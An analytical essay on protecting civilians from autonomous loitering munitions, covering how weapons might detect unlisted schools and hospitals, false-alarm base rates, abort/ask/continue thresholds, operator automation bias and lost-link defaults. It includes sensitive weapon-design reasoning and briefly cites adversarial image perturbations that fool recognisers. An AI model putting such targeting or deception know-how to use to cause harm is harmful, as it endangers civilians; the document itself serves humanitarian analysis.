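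Anduril, another American company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. If the operator is distracted or the link is jammed, a drone that needs approval will not strike, while one that proceeds unless the operator objects will. Since the same hardware can apparently work either way, a buyer should find out which setting the drone will use in the field.

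According to Ukrainian intelligence, the Russian V2U can select and attack targets where jamming rules out radio control, so no operator could call off an attack in those conditions. A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 being used in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, but its maker, STM, insists that a human operator carries out its strikes.

Almost all public information about wave-offs, in which an operator aborts a strike after launch, comes from manufacturers, the forces that use the weapons or their enemies. Videos published by the Israeli armed forces show missiles veering away after civilians came into view, so the manoeuvre can work, but an air force chooses which videos to release. Before relying on a wave-off, an officer would need to know how many seconds before impact the missile can last be diverted and how often the command gets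 through under jamming. Sales brochures rarely include either figure, and armed forces seldom publish their test results. Public descriptions of these weapons also do not include an abort that the weapon triggers itself when it detects civilians.

### The American civilian harm programme

If weapons in service can't recognise an unlisted school, its protection depends heavily on keeping the lists correct. For a few years the Pentagon had people working on that. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the people watching mistook an aid worker for a bomber. A year later Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan placed specialists in the military commands, directed staff to guard against seeing only what they expected, and set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress then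 wrote into law. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 made the plan standing policy.

The Pentagon began to dismantle the programme in 2025, under Hegseth. The instruction was still in effect in June 2026, when the Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026) listed it as a reference, but the listing does not show how many people were left to carry it out.

Wes Bryant told AP that the cuts also halted the centre's work on the no-strike lists. Nobody has shown that this work would have covered the school at Minab in time.

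## Detecting a protected object that is on no list

If nobody corrects the list before launch, the munition's own sensors may be the last chance to notice the school. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed giving weapons just enough software to refuse a strike if a protected site, a protective symbol or a sign of surrender turned up unexpectedly in the target area. The weapon would not weigh harm or choose targets, and the software would not interfere if headquarters had already considered a hospital in the area and approved the strike.

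The easiest way for an autonomous weapon to detect protected objects is to compare coordinates with a list. Recognising ambulances and red crosses is harder, and noticing that a scene doesn't match its label on the map is harder still.

### Looking up the position

To check its target against the list, the munition carries the coordinates of every listed site and calculates how far each one is from its aim point. It holds fire if any site is closer than a set distance, which should be the sum of the fragments' reach and the possible errors in the site's coordinates and the munition's own position. If those are 60, 20 and 10 metres, any listed site within 90 metres blocks the strike. The list should store outlines as well as points, since a school recorded as a point at its front gate may have a yard 100 metres from that gate.

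The calculation takes almost no computing power, and it would have been enough at Kunduz. But jamming can shift the position a munition gets from satellite navigation, and the software then checks the wrong place. Lookup also works badly for anything that moves. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can assign a mobile medical unit a fixed position in a database.

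Checking a location against a list of protected sites cannot distinguish an unlisted school from an empty field, because both return no match. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an internal American report attributed the misidentification at Minab to a "common" human error. If such errors are common, lookup alone is not enough to identify protected sites.

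### Recognising emblems, ambulances and hospitals

Recognition software doesn't need a list of places. Engineers train a detector on labelled pictures, and it then draws a box around each object of a type it has learned and gives the box a confidence score. Red crosses and red crescents should be among the easiest things to learn because they are designed to stand out. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, though success at one hospital is weak evidence that the software would work well elsewhere.

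Many weapons use thermal cameras, which detect differences in temperature, not colour. Loye (1997), in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras*, explained that these cameras can't see an ordinary red cross because its red and white parts are equally warm. The ICRC, where Loye was a technical adviser, therefore tested crosses made of a heat-reflecting tape that appears at a different temperature from its background. In March 1995, a helicopter flew over a lifeboat carrying taped crosses of 1.3 square metres, but continuous rain and thick cloud made them difficult to identify. That November, four taped flags on a roof, from two to ten metres across, gave much better results by day and by night. Visibility depended heavily on size, and a film of dew made the crosses harder to see.

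A rough calculation shows why size matters. Suppose a thermal camera has 640 pixels across a ten-degree view. From two kilometres away, each pixel covers about 55 centimetres, so the ten-metre flag is about 18 pixels wide. The two-metre flag is less than four pixels wide, too few to show a cross with a white border. At 500 metres the small flag is about 15 pixels wide, but a munition diving at 70 metres a second is only about seven seconds from impact.

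Medical vehicles are a harder case than hospitals. Hinck and colleagues note that armies use the same armoured vehicles, such as the German Boxer and the American M113, for both combat units and medics. They also describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for its own targets and attacks when an object meets two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. An armoured ambulance would presumably meet all three. The only difference is the painted cross, which the shell's infrared and radar sensors are unlikely to detect.

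The Geneva Conventions provide no emblem for schools, so software has to recognise them by their playgrounds, buses or children. A designer might try an open-vocabulary detector, which searches for whatever the user types in, without special training for "school bus" or "field hospital". Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five such detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories, and they performed poorly.

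| Detector | Share of objects found | False detections per true one | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 24.7% | 2.2 | 8.5 |
| LLMDet | 7.3% | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| YOLOE | 2.0% | 1.7 | 65.3 |
| YOLO-World | 1.5% | 1.4 | 52.1 |
| Grounding DINO, given all 80 names | 0.3% | 8.0 | 3.2 |

The two detectors fast enough for a diving munition found almost nothing. Grounding DINO did better when Tsourveloudis gave it only the names of categories present in each image, finding up to 3,409 objects instead of 218. He concludes that the main problem is confusion between similar names, which suggests giving a munition a short list of protected kinds instead of a long catalogue. But Grounding DINO still missed 96 percent of the objects, so confusion between names can't be the only problem, and a munition over an unfamiliar town would have no list of the categories in view.

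All five detectors were trained mainly on pictures taken at ground level, so these figures show how they perform without aerial training. Software trained on aerial images should do much better. Tsourveloudis also found that F1 scores varied widely between image collections, from 0.53 on one to 0.12 on another. F1 combines how well a detector finds objects and how well it avoids false detections, and a perfect score is 1. A maker's figure from one set of images is therefore a poor guide to performance over a different town.

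Suitable thermal images may be harder to find. One of the collections used in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has 2,595 images labeled by category of military vehicle, which helps with finding launchers but not clinics.

### Deceiving a recogniser, and emblems made for machines

Recognition software can also make mistakes that no person would make. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) recall experiments in which slight changes to pictures led software to classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. Galliott and Scholz describe stop signs with markings that looked like ordinary wear to people but made one program classify them as speed-limit signs every time. When other researchers tested software that first had to find the sign in the scene, as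 a weapon would, it made no errors. Galliott and Scholz doubt that any single trick would work at every angle, distance and light level, but they want more research. Enemies could hide a real emblem or imitate one, so designers also have to plan for deception.

Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that weapons could detect by radio. A hospital would constantly broadcast its position and a secret code. An approaching weapon would compare both with a database, send a query to a radio tag at the hospital, and abandon the attack when the tag replied. The researchers estimate that the signal could arrive up to 30 seconds before a missile does, which might be enough time to abort.

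The scheme requires new receivers on every weapon, and a doctor treating patients in a cellar is unlikely to have a transmitter. A munition under jamming may also be unable to query the database. If the hospital's signal carried a cryptographic signature, the munition could instead verify it with a key loaded before launch.

The ICRC is developing a digital emblem based on such a signature. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* explains that the emblem marks digital assets, such as a hospital's servers, as protected against cyber operations. It would not make the hospital building any more visible to a drone. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, the ICRC presented a prototype on 9 July 2026 and expects several more years of testing. The emblem also still needs technical standards. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is preparing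 a technical report, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, with a target date of January 2028. States would then have to write the emblem into law by amending an annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiating a new protocol.

### Noticing that the scene contradicts the map

A recogniser can find only the kinds of object its developers included. A more general check is to test whether the scene matches the weapon's target data. The map labels the long building "warehouse", so software can test whether the scene looks like other warehouses. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the data a program was built on. The software scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes a version in which any input with a confidence score below the threshold counts as out of distribution.

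One widely used score is the Mahalanobis distance, named after an Indian statistician. A higher value means a worse fit:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is a list of measurements from the new image, μ is the average of the same measurements over known warehouses, and Σ records how much those measurements vary, separately and together. Because of Σ, an unusual value counts for more when known warehouses differ little on that measurement.

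In practice z may contain hundreds of numbers from inside a neural network, but this example uses two. Suppose warehouses average two people outside and four lorries, both counts have a standard deviation of two, and the counts are unrelated. The scene by the road has twenty people and no lorries. The people contribute (18/2)² = 81 and the missing lorries contribute (4/2)² = 4, so D² is 85. Warehouses average 2 on this score, so the building clearly doesn't fit its label.

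The system should compare the building with warehouses in particular. If engineers had trained the network on all sorts of buildings, including schools, a general test for unfamiliar images might not flag a school.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. An engineer takes 999 images of real warehouses that weren't used to build the score, calculates D² for each, ranks the results from lowest to highest, and uses the 950th value as the threshold. If the next warehouse comes from the same pool as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it causes a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. This holds even if the neural network is bad, although a bad network will miss many schools.

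The guarantee fails when the new warehouse does not come from the same pool. If the engineer collected the images in summer and the munition flies over snow, the false-alarm rate could be far above 5 percent. Weather is a common cause of such problems, and *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in different weather for testing detectors. The guarantee also covers only one image at a time, but a munition that checks a hundred frames on its way down has many more chances to raise a false alarm. And 5 percent is an average, so one type of warehouse, such as one with a street market outside, might set off the alarm every time.

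This threshold also doesn't limit how often the detector misses a school. To set that limit, the engineer would have to repeat the procedure with images of schools. But a school that has moved into a warehouse probably looks unlike the schools in any image collection, so the guarantee would be least reliable for sites like this, where it is needed most.

Published test results can also hide a serious weakness. Researchers often report AUROC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that AUROC does not count unknown objects that a detector misses entirely. Many systems score only the things the detector has drawn a box around. If it draws no box around the children, they get no score, and the published AUROC may still be close to 1.

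### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a force makes 1,000 approaches, and in 10 of them there is a protected object that is on no list. The detector catches 90 percent of these objects and gives a false alarm on 5 percent of the other approaches.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted protected object | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No such object | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 9 of the about 59 alarms are true, or about 15 percent. Most are false because approaches without a protected object outnumber those with one 99 to 1, not because the detector is especially bad. If only one approach in 1,000 involved such an object, less than 2 percent of alarms would be true.

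Makers can describe this detector with very different numbers, so a buyer needs to ask what each percentage is a share of. Its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, but its false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, is about 85 percent. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports the false discovery rate together with the miss rate. Tsourveloudis gives OWLv2 a "false positive rate" of 69 percent, but this is the share of its detections that were false, so it isn't comparable with the 5 percent here.

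If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent instead of 5, nearly half the alarms would be true, provided the detector still caught 90 percent of the protected objects. However, a stricter threshold usually means more misses. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) deals with a similar problem, detecting rare drones by sound. It sets thresholds for false-alarm rates of 1 and 5 percent on one collection of background noise, then measures the actual rates on two others. Engineers could test a school detector in the same way, on data from towns not used to develop it.

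A second look at closer range may also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first look's, about 8 true alarms and 2 or 3 false ones would remain, and misses would rise from 1 to about 2. But the mistakes would probably be related, because the same fog, camera and training images affect both looks. Whether an alarm should stop the strike depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

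### What a camera cannot show

A closer view can identify some things that a distant sensor can't. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor maker and a research institute, illustrates this with invented scenarios. In one, a wide-area camera detects a group of people near a military camp, but the software can't determine whether they are playing or digging. A close-up camera then shows children at play. In another, an armoured vehicle stops beside a school, too far away for the system to interpret the movement around it. A drone sent to the scene detects wounded soldiers.

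Even up close, a camera can't show who is inside a building. Thermal cameras measure the heat of surfaces, and ordinary window glass blocks most of the infrared light they use. A school may therefore look emptier with 200 pupils at their desks than with 20 in the yard. A detector that relies on children being outdoors will work worst during lessons, when a strike would kill the most people.

A building's use is equally hard to determine from photographs. Ambulances outside suggest a hospital and lorries suggest a store, but troops can move into a school without changing how it looks from above. Detecting armed people doesn't establish a building's use either. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) suggests that software might identify a soldier as a human-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm, but an armed sentry lawfully guarding a hospital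 would also fit that description. The best evidence of use often comes from people on the ground or from public sources, such as the website of the school at Minab.

### May a designer leave the sensors out?

A designer could make the duty to cancel an attack less likely to arise by leaving out the sensors that would reveal the relevant facts. No general rule in the law of armed conflict specifies which sensors a weapon must have. Article 57 applies to the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks, and a designer usually does none of these things.

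Article 36 of Additional Protocol I comes closer to regulating design. It requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A munition that can't detect people would pass review for use in an empty desert, so leaving out the sensors is probably lawful in itself. But a proper review should conclude that the munition is unsuitable for searching a town. Galliott and Scholz want the ability to identify protected objects to become a recommended standard in these reviews.

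The officer who uses the munition has less freedom than the designer. If his unit also has a version with a working detector, he can hardly justify sending the one without it over a town, for the same reason that he should prefer a munition he can recall.

Sparrow draws a similar distinction in ethics when discussing weapons that cannot recognise surrender. The person who launches a weapon can check its possible targets if it strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few already under observation, but if it searches for a long time, nobody has looked at the particular target it hits. He suggests that a low overall risk may not be enough in that case, because the attacker may owe precautions to the particular person in danger. He leaves the question open, but his argument applies at least as strongly to children in a school yard as to soldiers who might surrender.

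Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (2026) treats emblem recognition as a precaution that armed forces could already take. This is most persuasive for munitions that already have a camera and a processor and lack only the software. A government might reply that a detector that interrupts 50 lawful strikes to catch 9 protected objects is not practicable, but it would have to build and test the detector to support that claim.

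## Choosing between abort, pause and continue

Suppose the munition from the opening flight carries a detector for people, and the detector raises an alarm about the yard beside the launcher. Most such alarms are false, but this one may be true. Before launch, people have to write a rule for how the munition should respond, without knowing which yard the rule will apply to.

### The options and their costs

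Abort, pause and continue cover at least seven different actions, and many munitions can perform only some of them.

| Action | What it requires | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon the strike | Room to turn away | The launcher survives and may fire |
| Circle and look again | Fuel, and a launcher that stays put | Time, and exposure to air defences |
| Ask a human | A working link and someone free to answer | Time, and a radio signal the enemy can trace |
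| Move the aim point | An estimate of where the fragments will go | A weaker hit, or harm to something on the other side |
| Attack another approved target | A second target within reach | All the checks start again |
| Dispose of the weapon | A way to disarm it, or an empty place to crash | The weapon, and perhaps someone at that place |
| Continue | Nothing further | The people in the yard, if the alarm is true |

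Circling is often the easiest way for a loitering munition to gather more information. At 50 metres a second, a circle with a radius of 500 metres takes about 63 seconds, and the view from the other side may show whether the warm shapes are children or air vents.

Moving the aim point usually achieves little. If fragments reach 60 metres and the yard is 30 metres away, aiming five metres further along the truck still leaves the yard within reach. A wall between the truck and the yard would help more, but in the opening flight the nearest wall belongs to the school.

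A munition may also switch to another approved target if its users allow it. Sari reports that Rafael leaves this to the customers who buy its SPICE-250 bomb. Their policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it can't find its assigned target. If it switches, Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I may also apply. It requires an attacker who could gain a similar military advantage from several objectives to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A munition that ranks launchers only by how well they match the stored pattern doesn't account for the danger to civilians.

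Aborting can kill people too, because the munition may come down with its explosives on board. If planners chose the disposal site from the same map that labelled the school a warehouse, a field shown as empty may now have a tent camp on it. A warhead that fails to explode on landing may injure whoever finds it. The disposal site therefore needs the same checks as the search area.

Soldiers may also die if an attack does not happen. In *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, Zając (2023) retells a case from the military lawyer Gary Solis. An American captain in Afghanistan was under fire and had to get two wounded men to safety. After trying other ways to drive the occupants out of a building, he fired missiles at it, knowing that a mother and her child were inside, and killed them both. The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that an army should count one of its soldiers'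 lives as roughly equal to one enemy civilian's. Zając thinks that, on this view, the captain's choice was acceptable if his men would otherwise have died, but would not have been if the building had contained two mothers with two children each.

The captain knew what he stood to lose by holding fire. A munition circling over a launcher usually has no data on whether the rockets are about to hit anyone, so people have to supply that information before launch or over the data link.

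### Three ways to meet the duties left after launch

Once the munition has selected the truck, a person or a machine must still weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. Sari describes three ways to do this.

The munition can bring humans back into the decision by sending them at least part of what its sensors have recorded and leaving the assessment to them. Sari expects this to slow the attack almost every time.

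**Automating the judgement.** Software would decide whether the harm is acceptable, which almost everyone agrees is beyond current AI. Zając proposes a more limited version in which people make the value judgement in advance. He divides a proportionality assessment into estimating the civilian harm, estimating the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Armed forces already use software for the first step, which he considers a matter of physics. For the other two, commanders in a conventional war of attrition could give each type of hardware a "price tag", the most civilian harm they would accept for destroying one. The weapon would then compare its estimate of the harm with that limit.

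Zając argues that soldiers in small units already reason in roughly this way, for instance when they judge that a tank worth several million dollars is worth an eighty-thousand-dollar missile. But he notes that a tank matters far more if it blocks the main road of a planned offensive, and a price set days earlier may not reflect that. A price also doesn't help if the weapon's estimate leaves out the school. Zając would protect power plants and similar sites by loading a database of their locations, but this wouldn't protect a site missing from it.

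Engineers can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, so that nobody has to decide whether the harm would be excessive. This is the least technically demanding option, but Sari warns that it would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. He adds that avoiding every risk to civilian objects is harder than avoiding every risk to civilians. In a town, almost any parked truck is within 60 metres of a house, so a munition that broke off for every house would almost never fire there.

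That may be a good argument for keeping the munition out of towns. If a force wants to use it there anyway, someone has to decide which concerns count and what confidence level the software must reach. An instruction to disengage "when in doubt" is too vague because it doesn't specify either.

### How much doubt justifies an abort

A simple sum can help to set the level of doubt. Let p be the chance that the strike would hit a protected entity. Let H be the harm if it does, and M the military advantage lost by a needless abort. Continuing has an expected cost of pH. Aborting has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, because the abort is needless only if no protected entity was there. The weapon should therefore abort if

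pH > (1 − p)M

which is the same as p > M / (H + M).

If a commander considers hitting a protected entity twenty times as bad as losing a good shot, then H is 20 and M is 1. The threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

The weapon's third choice is to ask a human. Suppose that asking carries a loss of 0.2, to cover the delay and the risk that the launcher drives off, and that the human always answers correctly. Asking then has a lower expected loss than continuing if 20p exceeds 0.2, which means p is above 1 percent, and a lower expected loss than aborting if 1 − p exceeds 0.2, which means p is below 80 percent. The weapon should therefore continue when p is below 1 percent, ask between 1 and 80 percent, and abort above 80 percent.

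| Chance of hitting a protected entity | Cost of continuing | Cost of asking | Cost of aborting | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.995 | Continue |
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 | Ask |
| 15% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | Ask |
| 90% | 18.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Abort |

The 15 percent row corresponds to the detector described earlier, for which only 9 of about 59 alarms were true. On these values, an alarm from that detector is still a good reason to give up a strike. Aborting after all 59 alarms would give up about 50 good shots, a loss of 50, but would prevent nine hits on protected entities, which would have been a loss of 180.

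The result depends heavily on M. If the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, the commander might set M at 10, which raises the threshold to 33 percent. The same alarm would no longer justify an abort. This dependence on M is uncomfortable because the munition can measure p to some extent but has almost no information about M.

Operator errors also narrow the range in which requesting a decision is worthwhile. If the operator is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether or not a protected entity is present, the weapon should request a decision only when the probability that one is present is between about 1.7 and 24 percent. If the operator is wrong more than about 40 percent of the time, the weapon should never request a decision, because either aborting or continuing immediately will always be better.

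Needless aborts can do harm beyond the lost shot. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), frequent false alarms can lead users to turn a system off. In one study of a system that automatically pulls aircraft up before they hit the ground, a pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough to make users do this. If an officer disables the school detector after a week of false alarms, it no longer protects anyone, so M should include some allowance for that risk.

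### Duties and prices

A lawyer would object that the law of armed conflict sets duties that a target's value cannot override. Suppose a commander values a target so highly that M is 1,000 while H stays at 20. The threshold rises to 98 percent, so the calculation would permit an attack on a building that was 95 percent certain to be a school. Article 57(2)(b) forbids that attack however valuable the target seems, and the presumption about schools would forbid it even at a much lower certainty.

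The objection also applies to strikes on lawful targets, where the law does call for weighing. Zając quotes Solis's remark that "no matrix, no order, no formula" resolves the dilemma of proportionality. Scholars disagree about unclear cases, and no choice of numbers for H and M can settle that disagreement. Yoram Dinstein considers harm "excessive" only when the disproportion is not in doubt, while Adil Haque argues that, ethically, combatants should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate.

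The objection is correct, so the sum must never be grounds for a strike that the legal decision tree rules out. Where the tree permits a strike, the sum can help decide whether to hold fire anyway.

An engineer may leave a classifier at the common setting of 50 percent without thinking of it as a moral choice. But by the formula, aborting only above 50 percent implies that killing the pupils is no worse than losing one shot at a launcher. A threshold of 10 percent implies that it is nine times as bad. Commanders may be unable to say whether it should count as 20 or 30 times as bad, but most would reject a ratio of 1 if they saw it.

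### The time available for a question

A question is useful only if the answer arrives before the last abort point. Suppose the system detects people when the munition is 2,000 metres away, and the munition needs 300 metres to break off. The answer must then arrive before the munition has travelled another 1,700 metres.

Suppose also that a reply takes 24 seconds: two for the software to confirm the alarm over several images, one each way for the radio link, five for the operator to notice the message, and fifteen to look and decide. In the opening flight, the reply took ten seconds on the assumption that the operator was already watching that munition's picture.

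| | At 50 m/s | At 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the last abort point | 34 s | 6.8 s |
| Time for the operator's reply | 24 s | 24 s |
| Margin | 10 s to spare | 17.2 s too late |
| Detection distance needed for a reply | 1,500 m | 6,300 m |

Only the slow munition can wait for an answer and still turn away. Even 6.8 seconds is optimistic for the fast one. At the same sideways acceleration, a weapon flying five times as fast has twenty-five times the turning radius, so it would probably need more than 300 metres to turn away.

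It is also optimistic to assume that the weapon can detect people at 2,000 metres. With the thermal camera described earlier, a child 1.3 metres tall would be only about two pixels high at that distance. If the software can't recognise the children until 1,000 metres, even the slow munition has too little time, at 14 seconds. A better camera can therefore help keep a human in control as much as a faster radio link can.

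Research on self-driving cars gives a rough idea of how quickly people can step in. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies in which an automated car asks its driver to take over. The average time in each study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds across studies. But those drivers were sitting in the car and mainly had to take control. A weapon's operator has to interpret an unfamiliar scene on a screen, and must do so correctly as well as quickly.

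### How well people answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a system's output despite good reason to accept it. Both have contributed to deaths in air defence. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot missile system killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of leaving it on its automatic settings.

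Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, although switching was often correct.

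*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) later used the same test to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, AI or human, was described as well tested, while testing made little difference to the public. This is a good reason to tell operators how often a detector is wrong.

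Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Algorithm aversion is still a real problem. The researchers cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

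The cadets are a favourable sample because their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now," as Horowitz told Defense One (2026). The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system has raised no alarm. These errors matter a great deal here because an operator who expects the munition to send a query about every school may stop looking for schools.

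Another pair of experiments gave much worse results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong then gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

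When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their initial answers were right 72 and 65 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent after the robot disagreed. At that accuracy, asking an operator would be worse than choosing immediately between aborting and continuing. However, the participants had no military training, and Holbrook and colleagues designed the memory test to make people unsure. Operators looking at a live picture should do better, though probably not when they can see only a few warm pixels.

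People seem warier of a machine's moral advice. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, a robot or a human advised participants on military dilemmas. Several of those advised by the robot questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following it blindly. But these were people's own accounts, and people who defer to a machine may not realise it. The two findings are compatible, since someone can distrust a robot's moral judgement and still believe its report of what is in a yard.

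This affects how the munition's prompt should be worded. If the message on the screen is "Target matched. Approve?", an operator who defers to the software will approve a strike on a school. If it is "Possible children. Abort?", the same operator will abort some valid strikes, which is a much smaller mistake in the sum. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. An operator could first look at the unmarked picture and give a provisional answer. That takes several seconds, which only the slow munition might have.

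Showing the user why the software is unsure also helps. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB describe an imagined submarine whose software can't decide whether a boat is military or civilian and asks the user for help. A heat map over the picture shows that the software is treating a harpoon as a sign of a military vessel. The user can see that the vessel is a fishing boat and disregard the harpoon.

### One operator, many munitions

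The discussion so far has assumed that the operator watches one munition. Armed forces want one person to supervise many, which is much of the appeal of autonomy. *GURU* (2026) describes trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including when communications were offline. American civil rules, by contrast, require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time.

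In other DARPA exercises, one person supervised a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can, because the commander completed the missions. But the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload. Completing the missions also doesn't show that a commander would notice if one of the 100 robots was about to attack a clinic.

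Evidence on smaller numbers of drones is mixed. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) found no significant rise in pilots' overall workload when they supervised more of Wing's delivery drones. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested 34 people on simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each seven-second clip, and participants had to report its colour. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but a sudden increase of eight or more reduced it. The researchers consider it impractical to set a single limit on how many drones a person can manage, because the limit depends on the task and the interface.

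*FleetScape* (2026) explains fan-out, a common estimate of how many drones one operator can handle. In its simplest form, it is the time a drone can work alone divided by the time its operator must spend on it whenever it needs attention. If each munition needs 20 seconds of attention every ten minutes, one person could in theory handle 30.

That average assumes the questions arrive one after another, but munitions searching the same town in the same fog will tend to raise alarms at the same time. If three questions arrive at once and the operator needs fifteen seconds to judge each, the replies arrive after 24, 39 and 54 seconds. The slow munition has only 34 seconds, so two of the three replies arrive too late. A force that assigns 30 munitions to one operator should therefore expect them to use the default response in many of the difficult cases.

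### When nobody answers

If the link drops or the operator is busy, the original calculation applies again. It favours aborting if the chance of hitting a protected entity is above 4.8 percent and continuing if it is below. The munition queried the operator because it estimated that chance at more than 1 percent. On these figures alone, it should still continue if the chance is between 1 and 4.8 percent.

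In practice it is better to abort there as well. Few detectors can reliably distinguish a 3 percent chance from a 6 percent one, and a wrong strike is counted as 20 times as bad as a needless abort. An enemy that is jamming the radio may also be jamming satellite navigation, so a lost link can itself be a warning. If one of the legal grounds for stopping is already apparent, continuing would be unlawful even if the calculation favours it. Directive 3000.09 leaves this default to the designer unless the strike would break a constraint that someone has set.

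The main argument against this default is that an enemy could exploit it. Once enemy forces learn that a munition aborts when it is in doubt and out of contact, they can jam the link and park their launchers beside anything that looks like a school. A force facing rocket fire every night will not accept that indefinitely.

Commanders could deal with this by approving exceptions in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. People with the authority to decide would consult experts and settle, without time pressure, what the weapon may do later. They would first watch slowed-down simulations of any decisions that are too quick for a person. Devitt does not specify which actions a directive may permit.

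For the munition over the town, a reasonable directive might read as follows:

1. If the doubt is about whether the aim point itself is protected, abort.
2. If the doubt is about people or objects nearby and there is time for an answer, break off, circle and ask.
3. If no answer arrives before fuel runs low or the launcher leaves, abort and fly to the disposal site.
4. Continue without an answer only if a named commander has approved it in advance for this type of target, area and period, the chance of hitting a protected entity is below the limit in that approval, and no legal ground for stopping is apparent.

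Breaking off the attack before asking an operator follows the practice for self-driving cars. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports a process, described by experts, in which a remote operator takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state, so nobody has to answer while it is still heading for an obstacle. A munition can't stop, but it can turn away from the town and circle over open ground. If the link then fails, it has already turned away from the school. A fast missile that can't make a second approach doesn't have this option, so its users must decide before launch whether it should abort or continue.

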